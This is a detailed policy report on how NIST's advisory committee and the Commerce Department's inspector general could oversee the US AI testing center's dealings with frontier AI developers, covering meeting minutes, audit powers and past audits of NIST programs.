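In June 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, by video and shared a session with Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser. According to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024), Kelly said the institute would test models directly and tell developers before release where they might need to reduce risks. She said it would also publish guidance that companies and independent evaluators could use in their own tests. She argued that this work would speed up innovation because safety builds trust and trust leads people to adopt AI.

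Kelly also said the institute planned to ensure that developers did not deploy frontier models with dangerous capabilities. The institute could not stop a release, so an obvious question was what it would do if a developer ignored its findings. The minutes list nine topics of discussion, including the misuse of models, the difference between general safety work and national security work, how widely to share information with other countries, and NIST's role in concerns about AI and the coming election. None of the nine directly mentions the institute's relations with developers, though members could have asked about them under the topic of its plans for the next twelve months.

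In June, members could still have influenced the terms of the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it signed two months later. They could have urged the institute to keep a right to publish its findings, or asked what it would offer in return for access.

At the same meeting, members heard that NIST had launched the institute by moving $10 million within its main research account, which Congress had cut by $33 million for 2024. For 2025, the administration was asking Congress for another $41.7 million to invest in the institute and expand NIST's other work under President Biden's executive order on AI. Members discussed the gap between what NIST requests and what Congress provides, but the minutes don't connect that discussion to the institute.

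The committee learned of the signed agreements in October. A paper that NIST (2024) sent to members before the meeting described them in one sentence as "formal collaboration on AI safety research, testing, and evaluation" with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its list of highlights also included a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University and a plan for keeping precise time on the moon. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) records that Cerf and Matusow both attended.

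At the end of a slide deck on its AI work, apparently from this meeting, NIST asked the members what future uses of AI they could envision for the institute and other NIST programs, and how the pace of AI was changing what American industry wanted from NIST. People from industry are well placed to answer the second question, but it puts them in the role of NIST's customers. A committee that answers only such questions won't find out whether the institute is too close to the companies it tests.

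### From the change of administration to the summer of 2026

The institute's survival was in doubt when the committee met on February 12, 2025, the day after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. NIST gave the members a long session on cybersecurity and another on workplace safety, but none on the institute, and the minutes don't mention it. NIST's leaders may not have known what would happen to the institute, or may not have felt free to discuss it in public.

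The committee met again in June 2025, a week after Lutnick renamed the institute. Officials described plans for two "acceleration centers", one for quantum technology and one for AI. The one for AI would bring together NIST, the newly renamed center and industry partners, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025). Members asked how NIST would measure success, balance quick results against long-term research, and divide responsibilities with outside partners. The question about partners is related to the problem of capture, but it concerned the planned acceleration centers, and the minutes don't list the renamed center's change of mission as a topic.

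At the end of the first day, Matusow asked members what they wanted to hear about in October. They named the acceleration centers, cybersecurity, safety, the budget, semiconductor research, and changes in leadership and organization. According to the minutes, nobody asked for a session on the center and its new mission.

The October meeting probably never took place. NIST had announced it for October 28 and 29 in the Federal Register notice *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology* (2025), but the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12.

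NIST next planned a two-day online meeting for February 2026. NIST's *February 11-12, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) included an hour-long panel on AI strategy with Austin Mayron, listed as the center's acting director. It is unclear whether this meeting took place. The agenda for March 27 repeated much of the February program, including the sessions on strategy, AI, facilities and communications, which suggests the March meeting replaced it. If so, the committee lost a chance to question the head of the center, because in March the center sent its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, instead.

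#### The March 2026 briefing

NIST's *March 27, 2026 VCAT Agenda* (2026) allotted one hour, including questions, to four speakers on AI. Besides Kane, they were a program analyst, the head of a division in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and the official in charge of NIST's own use of AI. The agenda set aside separate discussion time for NIST's buildings and its communications research, but not for AI.

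One of the slide deck's 28 pages covered the center's partnerships and outlined what the developer agreements allow, including the confidential sharing of results. It should have prompted questions from members, such as who decides which results stay confidential, whether a developer can delay a report, and which three "frontier labs" had signed. The names of the labs would have shown whether NIST had a third agreement it hadn't announced.

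NIST's minutes list three topics of discussion after the briefing: coordination between NIST's laboratories, the use of AI inside NIST, and the consortium's evolution. None concerns the terms of the agreements. The consortium involves developers, but the minutes don't record what committee members said about it.

NIST again supplied its own questions, on the second-to-last page of the deck. It asked what strategies it should use to engage outside groups on AI, which areas of AI not covered that day interested the committee, and how it could speed up partnerships and the recruitment of talented AI researchers. The second question let the committee raise anything. In the third, NIST treated closer ties and faster hiring simply as goals, although both can also make the center more dependent on developers. A skeptical committee might have asked what safeguards would accompany them.

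One outsider at the meeting was Chris Fall, listed in the attendance record as a Commerce Department official. The department made him the center's director within weeks, so the new director had heard what NIST told the committee about the center and could have followed up on any concerns members raised.

#### The June 2026 meeting

The committee next met on June 16 and 17. Shortly before, the center had announced its new agreements with developers, and White House officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments. NIST's *June 16* (2026) agenda listed open sessions on manufacturing, cybersecurity, robotics, the budget, quantum technology, biotechnology and standards, but none on AI or the center.

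Members may have discussed the center in the closed session, since "organizational policy" and "programmatic prioritization" could easily include it. They may also have raised it during the cybersecurity update. NIST does not appear to have published minutes of the June meeting, so the March 2026 minutes remain the latest account of the committee's discussions. The public therefore can't tell whether members asked about the halt on publication, a policy change clearly within their remit.

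Members of the public can also bring up the center at the committee's meetings. NIST usually reserves about half an hour at each meeting for outside speakers, who get three to five minutes each, but it doesn't answer their questions. Nobody spoke at the meetings of June 2024, February 2025 or June 2025. The only speaker in March 2026, a technology intern for the city of St. George, Utah, asked NIST to make its guidance easier for local governments to apply.

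### How much the minutes can prove

NIST's minutes often give a presentation a page and the discussion a few bullet points, without recording who asked what or how NIST answered. The March minutes reduced a presentation's page on partnerships to one sentence about agreements to test models before release. They left out that the center shares its results with developers in confidence.

FACA sets a higher standard than this, requiring minutes to describe the matters discussed completely and accurately. Shaw and Holland certified the March minutes as accurate and complete, so a long exchange about developers' rights over publication should have appeared in the list of topics. But a short question could easily have gone unrecorded, especially if Kane answered it during his presentation.

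NIST has linked video recordings to its minutes since June 2025. The recording of the March session is better evidence than the list of topics because it would show whether anyone asked about the agreements and whether Kane answered or deflected. The minutes suggest only that the agreements were not a main subject of discussion.

### The annual reports

The annual report is the committee's most formal way to raise a problem with Congress. NIST does not have to reply to it, but in 2024 and 2025 NIST's leaders went through the recommendations with the committee in person.

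In June 2024, Locascio answered the report for 2023. The committee had asked NIST to choose new priorities among emerging technologies, explain its work better, avoid duplicating other agencies and maintain American leadership in international standards. It had also made recommendations about buildings, hiring, safety training and diversity. Locascio replied that NIST had begun using flexible hiring rules to attract technical talent and had hired a communications strategist for AI and semiconductors. NIST's account of her reply includes no recommendation about testing models or dealing with their developers, which isn't surprising because the institute was only weeks old at the end of 2023.

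The report for 2024 is a better test, because the institute signed its agreements that year. The report's five themes were NIST's core mission, emerging technologies, manufacturing, future planning and the budget. While finishing it in February 2025, members also named national security, competitiveness and AI leadership as areas to emphasize. That June, NIST's chief of staff, Jason Boehm, described what NIST had done or would do to carry out fifteen of the report's recommendations. NIST's minutes don't list the fifteen. Some may have concerned AI, but the themes suggest that members were thinking about NIST's resources and America's lead in AI rather than the institute's independence from developers.

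In March 2026 the committee was still deciding what to write in its report for 2025. Members chose to cover the budget and congressional earmarks, ways to charge for NIST's services, coordination between agencies, and the convergence of emerging technologies. Holland assigned members to draft the sections. The charges under discussion were for industrial datasets and calibrations. If NIST also charged for model tests, the center would depend on developers for income as well as access, and the committee would need to weigh that dependence before recommending such charges.

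These priorities are understandable given the committee's wider job. NIST had a budget of $1.8 billion for 2026, including $663 million in earmarks that it passes on to others, and a maintenance backlog of $1.7 billion. The center's $10 million appropriation is about half a percent of NIST's budget, so the committee would hardly discuss the center if it divided its time in proportion to funding.

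### Can questions work without legal powers?

The best evidence that the committee can influence NIST comes from workplace safety. After a worker died at NIST's Engineering Laboratory, NIST's safety officers reported to the committee at successive meetings. Members told them to set numerical targets instead of just watching trends, and to pay more attention to early warnings such as near misses. In June 2024 NIST set targets for 17 safety indicators, and it launched a dashboard where staff could follow incidents, training and repairs. According to NIST, Elizabeth Mackey, the chief safety officer, credited the committee's recommendation for the targets. A year later her acting successor reported progress on four more recommendations.

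The committee was one of several sources of pressure. A separate safety commission had produced 35 recommendations after the death, and federal rules already required NIST to inspect every workplace. Still, the committee's members, who had no power to order changes, got specific ones by returning to the subject and asking for numbers.

Committee members can also question safety at NIST's facilities more easily than the center's model testing. In 2024 Mackey reported that NIST had inspected 3,700 of its 9,339 listed spaces in the previous year, so members could see the shortfall and ask about it again next time. The March 2026 slides on the center did not include how many models it had tested, how long developers gave it for testing, or how often they fixed the problems it found. Members knew what kinds of tests the center ran but had little information for judging its dealings with any company.

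Skeptics can point out that NIST controls almost everything the committee learns. NIST's director chooses the members, a NIST employee approves the agenda, and NIST officials give most of the briefings. The director is now also the center's acting head, so he can choose the people who would question him about it. An official could give a truthful briefing that left out a dispute with a developer or a report the center had dropped, and members who didn't know about it would have no reason to ask.

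The committee is also limited by its members' expertise. The known specialties of the 2026 members include physics, medicine and optical chips. They can judge whether a measurement is sound, and much of the center's work is measurement. But they may be less likely to notice that a developer has supplied a model too late for a proper test, or with safeguards that hide what it can do. Matusow and Cerf knew the industry better, but their employers had interests in it.

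The committee's lack of legal powers only partly explains its limited record on the center. Members could have asked about publication rights in March without seeing confidential documents, and they could have put the center on their list of topics in June 2025. The committee has used a subcommittee to study American participation in international standards, and it could set up another for the center. It could also ask the director for the staff that the statute allows, or write a special report to Congress. There is no public sign that it has done any of these for the center.

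The safety example suggests where it could start. Members could ask NIST to report the same few figures at every meeting:

- how many unreleased models each developer offered, and how many the center asked for but did not get
- how many days the center had to test each model before its release
- how often a developer asked the center to change or delay a report, and how often the center agreed
- how many completed assessments remained unpublished, and who had decided to withhold them

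NIST could combine the figures for all developers if a company's numbers were confidential. A sudden fall in testing time, or a growing number of unpublished reports, would give committee members something specific to ask about. If NIST refused to provide the figures, the committee could report the refusal in its annual report, where Congress would see it. But members would have to trust any figures they received, because they have no right to check them against the center's files.

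## What may the Commerce inspector general demand to see?

The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand almost any record the center holds, including its agreements with developers and its unpublished test results. If only a developer has a record, the inspector general can subpoena it, and a court can enforce the subpoena. But the office cannot make a developer's employees testify, and it cannot order the center to change a policy.

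These powers come from the Inspector General Act of 1978, now chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The act created the office partly to keep the secretary and Congress informed of problems in the department.

### Records inside the department

The act gives the inspector general timely access to all records available to the department that relate to its programs and operations, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". There are two exceptions. The attorney general can refuse access to material from federal grand juries, which decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges, and another law can limit access if it expressly mentions the inspector general and the limit. Neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the CRADA statute does so, so neither stops the office from reading a developer's secrets. A confidentiality clause in a developer agreement can't stop it either, because NIST cannot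 sign away a right that Congress gave to the inspector general.

Classified test results fall under the same rule, though auditors would need security clearances to read them. The word "available" leaves a bigger gap in the inspector general's access. If a developer runs a model on its own servers and the center's testers reach it over the internet, the center may have only the prompts and answers it saved, and the developer's own logs would not be department records.

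If officials unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the secretary without delay. Under a 2022 amendment, the inspector general must also notify Congress if the records still haven't arrived 30 days later. The office can't subpoena its own department, so Congress would have to press the department for the records.

Officials can also hide records without openly refusing to hand them over. The Commerce inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a case at the First Responder Network Authority, a Commerce body that oversees a communications network for emergency services. Senior officials there altered and withheld documents that auditors requested, intimidated staff who spoke to the auditors, and retaliated against an employee who cooperated. Auditors who receive an incomplete file may not notice what is missing unless an insider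 tells them.

### Records and people outside the department

A subpoena can cover documents, electronic data and physical objects that the office needs for its work. If a developer refused to comply, the office would have to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. Courts generally enforce subpoenas when the agency has a lawful purpose and the records are reasonably relevant to it. According to an undated legal analysis posted by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, courts have upheld subpoenas from inspectors general even when the inspectors general were working with criminal prosecutors.

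The office could therefore subpoena a developer's emails with the center, and probably its internal emails about the center. For example, an email in which executives discussed withholding their next model until the center softened a report would be plainly relevant. The office would find it harder to defend a demand for all of a company's safety records, because it oversees the Commerce Department, not the AI industry.

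The Inspector General Act lists "answers" among the things a subpoena can cover, but not testimony. That may allow written questions, but it doesn't clearly allow investigators to summon a witness. In 2018 a House committee backed a bill to strengthen this power, the Inspector General Subpoena Authority Act, according to *House Report 115-799*. The Inspector General Act's subpoena provision still doesn't mention testimony.

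The department can discipline current employees who refuse to cooperate, although they need not give answers that would incriminate them. A former official or a developer's employee can decline an interview. In fiscal 2025 the Commerce inspector general's office closed an investigation of a senior official without completing it because of a lack of cooperation, according to the office's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027*.

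The Commerce inspector general has less power over other federal agencies than over a private company. The office can request an agency's records but not subpoena them, and the agency has to comply only as far as is practical and its own laws and regulations allow. This limit has become more important since the June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading role in classified testing, because the inspector general can only request test results that the NSA keeps.

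The inspector general can likewise read emails that Cairncross's White House staff sent to the center, because they are in Commerce's files, but has no right to demand emails that White House officials sent only to each other. If the administration carries out its reported plan to move three senior center officials to the White House, the inspector general may have no right to demand some of their future records.

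In criminal cases, the office's agents can also make arrests and carry out search warrants, with the attorney general's authorization. If they had probable cause to believe a center official had broken the criminal conflict-of-interest law, they could ask a judge for a warrant to search the official's personal phone.

### Applying the powers to the center's dealings

At each of the six points of contact between the center and developers, some of the evidence is in Commerce's files and some is elsewhere:

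| Point of contact | What the office can demand from Commerce | What it would have to subpoena or request |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Signed texts, drafts and correspondence | A developer's instructions to its negotiators |
| Models and test results | The center's logs and its reports to developers | Server logs held by a developer, results held by the NSA |
| Publication | Drafts, comments and approval dates | Internal White House discussions |
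| People who change sides | Work emails, ethics notices and financial disclosures | A developer's emails with a job candidate |
| Money and free access | Invoices and records of gifts | A developer's record of charges it waived |
| Choice of tests | Test plans and requests for access | A developer's reasons for withholding a model |

The office could examine an employee's job talks with a developer from both sides, by reading the employee's work emails and subpoenaing the developer's.

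The inspector general's office has handled a similar case elsewhere in the department. In August 2023 a senior official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce agency, sought a job with an organization pursuing a broadband grant from the agency. The official later helped a child get an unadvertised internship, against the advice of ethics officials. The agency accepted the office's findings and removed the official. The office closed the case in January 2026, almost two and a half years after the official sought the job. In that time an AI developer can release several generations of models.

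Access to files is less useful when officials don't write down the reasons for their decisions. In March 2026 the office reported that it could not verify how the Census Bureau chose the sites for a trial census, because the bureau had no documents showing its reasoning. Auditors would face the same problem if the center's staff dropped a test after an unrecorded phone call with a developer.

### What the office can publish

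Secrecy laws limit what the office can publish much more than what it can read. The act does not authorize the office to publish information that another law protects from disclosure, that an executive order requires it to keep secret for national security, or that is part of an ongoing criminal investigation. A public report on the center would probably leave out a model's technical details and any vulnerability the developer had not fixed.

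Under the U.S. Code, these limits on public disclosure do not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress or its committees, apart from certain tax records. A committee could therefore learn of a bad test result that the office had removed from the public version of its report.

The department can also push to keep unclassified reports secret. In January 2026 the office finished an evaluation of how the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce, responds to cyberattacks. The department asserted that the report was "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that doesn't qualify as classified, and the office did not release it. Commerce could say the same of a report that described models' hacking abilities.

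If an audit names a company, such as an AI developer, the inspector general must notify it and give it 30 days from publication to respond in writing. The office then attaches the response to the report. The company cannot veto the report, and it loses the right to respond if it refused to provide information for the audit.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The act lets the inspector general investigate employees' complaints about violations of law or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and specific dangers to public health or safety. A tester at the center could complain, for example, that a manager removed a finding to please a developer. The tester would not have to show that the manager broke a written rule, because abuse of authority is enough. This has mattered more since August, when the department weakened its scientific integrity policy.

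When an employee complains to the office, the U.S. Code bars the office from revealing the employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. Managers may not punish an employee for complaining unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. A whistleblower protection coordinator in the office explains these rights to employees but cannot act as their lawyer.

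In the First Responder Network Authority case, the protections worked, but only after an official had retaliated against an employee. The official resigned, and the department restored the employee to a senior executive position and removed the negative performance ratings.

Anyone can call the inspector general's hotline, including a developer's engineers. The office also investigates retaliation against employees of the department's contractors and grantees. A developer with an unpaid memorandum of understanding may be neither a contractor nor a grantee, so its engineers might not have that protection if the company fired them for calling.

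The office doesn't investigate most complaints itself. In fiscal 2025 it handled 1,442 hotline contacts, referred 409 of them to department managers and opened 49 investigations. A complaint about the center that the office referred to managers could reach NIST's director, who is also the center's acting head. In December 2021 the office made two recommendations about how the department responds to hotline complaints, and by March 2026 the department had carried out neither.

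### Reports to Congress

The inspector general reports on the office's work twice a year, by April 30 and October 31. The secretary must send each report to Congress within 30 days and may add comments. Each report must describe serious problems, overdue recommendations, and any attempt by the department to interfere with the office or delay its access to information. The office listed no interference or delays for the six months that ended in March 2026.

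Urgent problems can reach Congress by a faster route, often called a seven-day letter. The inspector general must immediately report any "particularly serious or flagrant" problem he or she learns of to the secretary, who then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress with any comments. If the inspector general found that the center had hidden a dangerous test result at a developer's request, this letter could alert Congress long before an audit was finished.

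### What follows a finding

The office sends an audit's recommendations to the secretary and the relevant congressional committees, and must post them online within three days unless secrecy laws prevent it. The department has six months to decide how to respond to each finding and 12 months from the report's date to complete that action. The office must keep listing the matter in its reports to Congress until the department finishes.

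The department often misses the second deadline. According to the inspector general's office, by the end of March 2026 the department had not fully carried out 142 of the 641 recommendations the office had made since fiscal 2020, even though it had agreed to them. NIST accounted for 17 of the 142, and the oldest dated from November 2019.

Sometimes an agency overrules the result of an audit. In 2025 the inspector general's office reported problems in a NIST program that supports small manufacturers. A funding recipient appealed a debt arising from the report, and in November NIST told the office it had waived the entire amount.

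The same limits would apply at the center. The office could recommend that NIST keep a right to publish in every developer agreement, or that the center record each developer's requests for changes to a report, but NIST could decline. The inspector general also couldn't lift the halt on publication, though an audit could establish who ordered it and what legal authority they had.

An investigation of a person can lead to stronger consequences, but other officials impose them. The department decides whether to discipline an employee. An inspector general who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a federal crime must promptly tell the attorney general, who decides whether to prosecute.

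Prosecutors often decline the inspector general's criminal referrals. The 2026 semiannual report describes four investigations of senior employees that the office referred for prosecution, one of them twice. The Justice Department declined all five referrals on the day it received them, including those in the First Responder Network Authority and job-seeking cases. The speed suggests that prosecutors had already decided what kinds of case they would take, but it doesn't show whether the evidence was weak. The government can also pursue a civil claim. In another conflict-of-interest case, a Patent and Trademark Office employee agreed to pay $500,000.

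### How independent is the inspector general?

The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and must choose without regard to political affiliation, based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. The inspector general works under the secretary's general supervision, but neither the secretary nor the deputy secretary may block an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Congress has made exceptions for some other departments. The treasury secretary, for example, may stop certain inquiries that involve sensitive information. The law has no such exception for Commerce.

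Only the president can remove the inspector general. The president must first give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice with "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government without giving this notice.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the plaintiffs because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The ruling left the notice rule in force, but the rule gives little protection to an inspector general whom the president is determined to remove.

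Other provisions would make it harder to suppress an inquiry by dismissing the inspector general. Within 15 days of a removal, the acting head must tell Congress what audits and investigations were under way. The deputy normally takes over, and anyone the president chooses instead must come from the staff of an inspector general's office, so the president can't fill the vacancy temporarily with a political aide.

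The Commerce office already had an acting head in October 2024, so the January dismissals probably did not remove a Senate-confirmed inspector general there. An acting head also signed the office's work in December 2025. Duane Townsend signed the report for the six months to March 2026 as the official "Performing the Duties of Inspector General", a title agencies often use after the legal time limit on acting service runs out. It is unclear whether a confirmed inspector general had replaced him by late 2026.

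Townsend had the same legal powers as a confirmed inspector general. An unconfirmed head may still be more cautious, especially if they want the permanent job, which only the president can offer. The office still pursued cases against senior officials at three Commerce agencies during the vacancy, but none required it to challenge the secretary or the White House, as an inquiry into the halt on publication would.

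### Money and staff

Congress gave the office $48 million for 2026, enough for 175 positions. The office assigns 112 of them to audits and evaluations and 48 to investigations. It also receives smaller sums for particular tasks, such as overseeing the Patent and Trademark Office. The department has a budget of about $11 billion and about 40,000 employees, or roughly 230 employees for each of the office's positions.

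For 2027 the president has asked Congress to cut the inspector general's appropriation to $38 million and the staff to 143. The inspector general's office had requested $52.25 million in total, including transfers from other agencies, and the president's budget proposed $40.45 million. The gap is public because the law requires the budget to show what each inspector general requested.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in its budget submission that a cut of this size would limit it mainly to legally required work and a few high-risk areas. It would have much less money for audits it chose to do, and might refer more complaints to the department. No law requires an audit of the center, so under the proposed budget the office would be unlikely to start one unless it ranked the center among the department's greatest risks or Congress told it to.

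## Has the inspector general examined the center?

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) does not appear to have published or announced an audit of the center. The center is missing from the office's work plans for fiscal 2025 and 2026, its semiannual report through March 2026, and the newest entries on its public list of reports as of early November 2026. In the same period, the office examined several other NIST programs, including one that costs less than the center.

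### How the office chooses its audits

The office's auditors write a plan for each federal fiscal year, which begins on October 1. They assess the risks in the department's main programs. According to the Department of Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), they also consider:

- audits required by a law, a regulation or special-purpose funding
- the office's yearly report on the department's most serious management challenges
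- the department's strategic goals
- GAO's list of high-risk federal programs
- requests from Congress, department officials and others
- problems they noticed in recent work, including hotline tips and investigations

The auditors have published an average of 29 reports a year since fiscal 2023, for a department with 13 bureaus. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2025 Work Plan* (2025) labels 8 of its 22 projects mandatory, and the next year's plan labels 11 of 23 mandatory.

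No law requires an audit of the center, so the inspector general would have to choose it over other discretionary audits. A request from Congress would make that more likely. But when Senator Ted Budd and Rep. Ro Khanna raised concerns about the center's publications in 2026, they wrote to White House officials and Secretary Lutnick, not to the inspector general.

### The NIST programs it chose

The fiscal 2025 plan lists one NIST project, a mandatory review of the semiconductor incentives program, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. The fiscal 2026 plan lists two NIST projects. In the mandatory one, auditors will check how well NIST oversees semiconductor payments and whether companies spent the money properly. The other is a discretionary audit of awards under Manufacturing USA, a network of manufacturing research institutes.

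The office has since started both. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Audit of NIST's Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements* (2026), an August 3 memo to NIST's director, Arvind Raman, announced the first. An audit of the center would probably begin with a similar memo to Raman, who is also the center's acting head.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General has repeatedly examined the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, through which NIST supports small manufacturers. The program accounted for 16 of the 17 accepted recommendations that NIST had yet to carry out by March 2026, according to the office's tables. At Raman's confirmation hearing that month, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, noted that the office had not yet released a final audit connected with the program, Manufacturing Dive reported.

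Two discretionary projects elsewhere in the 2026 plan come closer to the center's work. One is an audit of how the department oversees exports of advanced computing technology, including AI chips, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In the other, auditors will check whether a government test laboratory operates effectively and follows applicable rules. The laboratory serves the emergency-services network that AT&T runs under contract. The office is evidently willing to examine both sensitive AI policy and government testing.

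By early November, the office had not listed a plan for fiscal 2027 among its newest reports. It published the previous two plans in January and March, so this isn't a sign of delay.

### AI in the yearly list of challenges

The law requires the inspector general to report each year on the department's most serious management challenges. The Department of Commerce OIG (2026) told Congress that it focuses its oversight on those challenges, so a program that appears in the report is more likely to face an audit.

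The report for fiscal 2025, the Department of Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2024), came out in October 2024, two months after the institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its section on AI dealt mostly with the department's own systems. The department had reported 52 uses of AI, and the office warned about "shadow AI", meaning systems staff use without approval. The office also noted that four new NIST publications had strengthened NIST's lead role in setting standards for the government, but that much of this guidance was voluntary. The institute's agreements with developers shared this weakness because they were also voluntary.

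A year later, the office's interest in AI had narrowed. The AI section of the Department of Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) covered the department's adoption of AI and the Patent and Trademark Office's use of it, but not NIST's testing of companies' models. The White House had told agencies to adopt AI faster, while the department's chief information officer was short 35 percent of his staff. The inspector general had found in an earlier audit that the patent office had no measurable objectives for judging whether its AI tools worked and no plan for managing their particular risks.

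The 2025 report did give NIST its own section, on its decaying buildings. In that section, the inspector general's office cited several warnings about the buildings' condition, including the visiting committee's annual report for 2022 and a longer study by the National Academies. This suggests that the committee could draw auditors' attention to the center in the same way. If members wrote in an annual report that developers were giving the center too little time for tests, the office could cite that as a reason to look further.

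For fiscal 2027 the office reorganized its report under three new headings, including "Safeguarding National Security and American Business Interests", according to the Department of Commerce OIG's list of reports. The center would fit under that heading because its work involves both aims. But the published summary doesn't name any programs, so it's unclear whether the office now counts the center among the department's serious challenges.

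### What auditors found at the vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database is a free public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. A contractor's analysts add details to each entry, such as which products the flaw affects and how severe it is. In February 2024 the contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. NIST awarded a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. Instead the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, according to the Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

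The office examined whether NIST's process for handling the flaws was effective and sustainable. It called the review an evaluation, which follows different professional standards from an audit but also ends in a report with recommendations. From June 2025 to April 2026, the reviewers read contracts, procedures and meeting notes. They watched analysts at work and interviewed NIST managers, outside experts and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs a similar program.

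The reviewers calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month to meet the deadline it had publicly promised. Even a fully trained team that did nothing else could have processed only about 5,300.

The reviewers also tested how much severity scores depend on who assigns them. NIST scores flaws under an industry standard. Three of the office's own cybersecurity specialists applied that standard to a random sample of flaws, with two scoring each one. The two specialists agreed on only 8 of 69 flaws. The reviewers found similar inconsistency when they tried an AI model.

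No law sets out how NIST must run the database, so the reviewers judged it against the White House budget office's general rules for managing programs. They asked for the database's strategic plan and learned that NIST didn't have one. They also decided that one weekday was a reasonable time for NIST to finish its work on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. NIST had missed that limit in 34 percent of 226 cases.

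The office also found that NIST and CISA had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. It made six recommendations, including a strategic plan, a new target date for clearing the backlog, and immediate coordination with CISA.

#### How NIST responded

NIST accepted all six recommendations, but its lawyers rejected the report. They argued that the draft was unfair and ignored laws that affect the database, such as one requiring NIST to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The inspector general's office added some legal background to the final version. It also changed a sentence estimating that NIST would save $800,000 over two years if it were to "fully stop" scoring flaws. The final version gives the same estimate for minimizing that work.

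The office printed NIST's objections with the report, so readers can judge whether the office gave way on wording or on substance. They cannot do this when a developer objects to the center's private report on its model.

The review had an effect before it was published. On April 15, about two weeks after the draft was dated, NIST announced that it would fully process only the flaws that met new criteria. NIST had until July 25 to submit a formal action plan, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*.

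The reasoning behind one of the office's recommendations would be risky if auditors applied it to the center. NIST officials had said that people who submit flaws to the database may rate them in a biased way, so checks by NIST's analysts were useful. The office replied that NIST had offered no evidence of bias, and recommended that NIST do less scoring of its own. This makes sense for a database with a huge backlog and scores that vary from one expert to another. But the same reasoning could lead an auditor to tell the center to rely on developers' own safety tests to save money. The center would then be less likely to find problems that the developers had missed or preferred not to find.

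### What auditors found in the semiconductor program

The semiconductor program resembles the center's work in a different way, because it requires NIST to judge individual companies. The program manages up to $125 billion in grants, loans and loan guarantees. In February 2025 the inspector general's office opened an audit of whether the companies receiving this help were legally eligible for it (Department of Commerce OIG, *Audit of Semiconductor Incentives Program Eligibility*, 2025).

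What seems to be the resulting report, published in 2026, was mostly favorable. The auditors concluded that NIST had sufficiently assessed whether applicants were eligible. But they also noted three risks to watch in later audits:

- NIST awarded nearly all the announced funding within ten weeks.
- NIST's program office let three companies use equipment from Chinese suppliers.
- Four companies submitted letters of support with similar language.

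None of these proves misconduct. Letters of support are meant to show independent backing for a project, so similar wording may mean that someone coordinated them. It may also mean only that the companies used the same consultant or sent their supporters the same template. The office reported the similarity but did not treat it as a breach of the eligibility rules.

An audit of the center could use the same approach. Even if the center had followed every rule, auditors could report that it gave one developer exceptions it refused to others, or that several developers used matching language to ask for the same change in its guidance. Such patterns would not prove capture, but they would help Congress decide what to ask about.

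### Which methods would work at the center

Auditors could easily repeat the capacity calculation. They would compare the number of models that developers release with the number of testers at the center and the hours a proper test takes. If the center could thoroughly test only half the models it received, the auditors could examine how it chose which to test and whether developers had influenced the choice.

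Auditors could also check a sample of decisions against the files. In another 2026 audit, of grants for wireless technology, the Department of Commerce OIG found that officials could not properly support the award decisions it sampled. At the center, auditors could pick twenty completed tests and look for the reasons behind any changed findings. If the files gave no reasons, the auditors could report that as an audit finding.

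Redoing the center's tests would be harder than scoring the flaws in the database, for which the office's specialists needed only public information. To repeat a pre-release test, auditors would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. They could still grade the model's saved answers independently. They could repeat the whole test for Chinese open-weight models, but the center has the least reason to favor those models' developers.

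A survey like the one the office used in its database review could mislead auditors if they used it to review the center. The office surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had complained publicly about the database, and 90 percent of those who replied were dissatisfied with NIST's updates on the backlog. If auditors asked the five developers about the center, praise might mean that its tests were useful or that they were easy to pass. Officials in other agencies who use the center's results would be better judges.

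Comparing programs would also be harder. The reviewers found the duplicated work by comparing NIST's program with CISA's, using public data and interviews with both agencies. Comparing the center with the NSA in the same way could show whether both were running the same cyber tests, or whether neither was running a test because each assumed the other was. But the inspector general can only request the NSA's records, and much of what the auditors learned might be classified.

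The semiconductor auditors also had the advantage of a file to inspect and rules to check it against, because companies must apply for a subsidy, meet conditions set in law and account for the money. Developers give the center access voluntarily, and no known term of their agreements requires them to keep records for auditors. A review of the center would therefore have to rely more on the center's own notes and emails.

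### Could an inquiry be under way in private?

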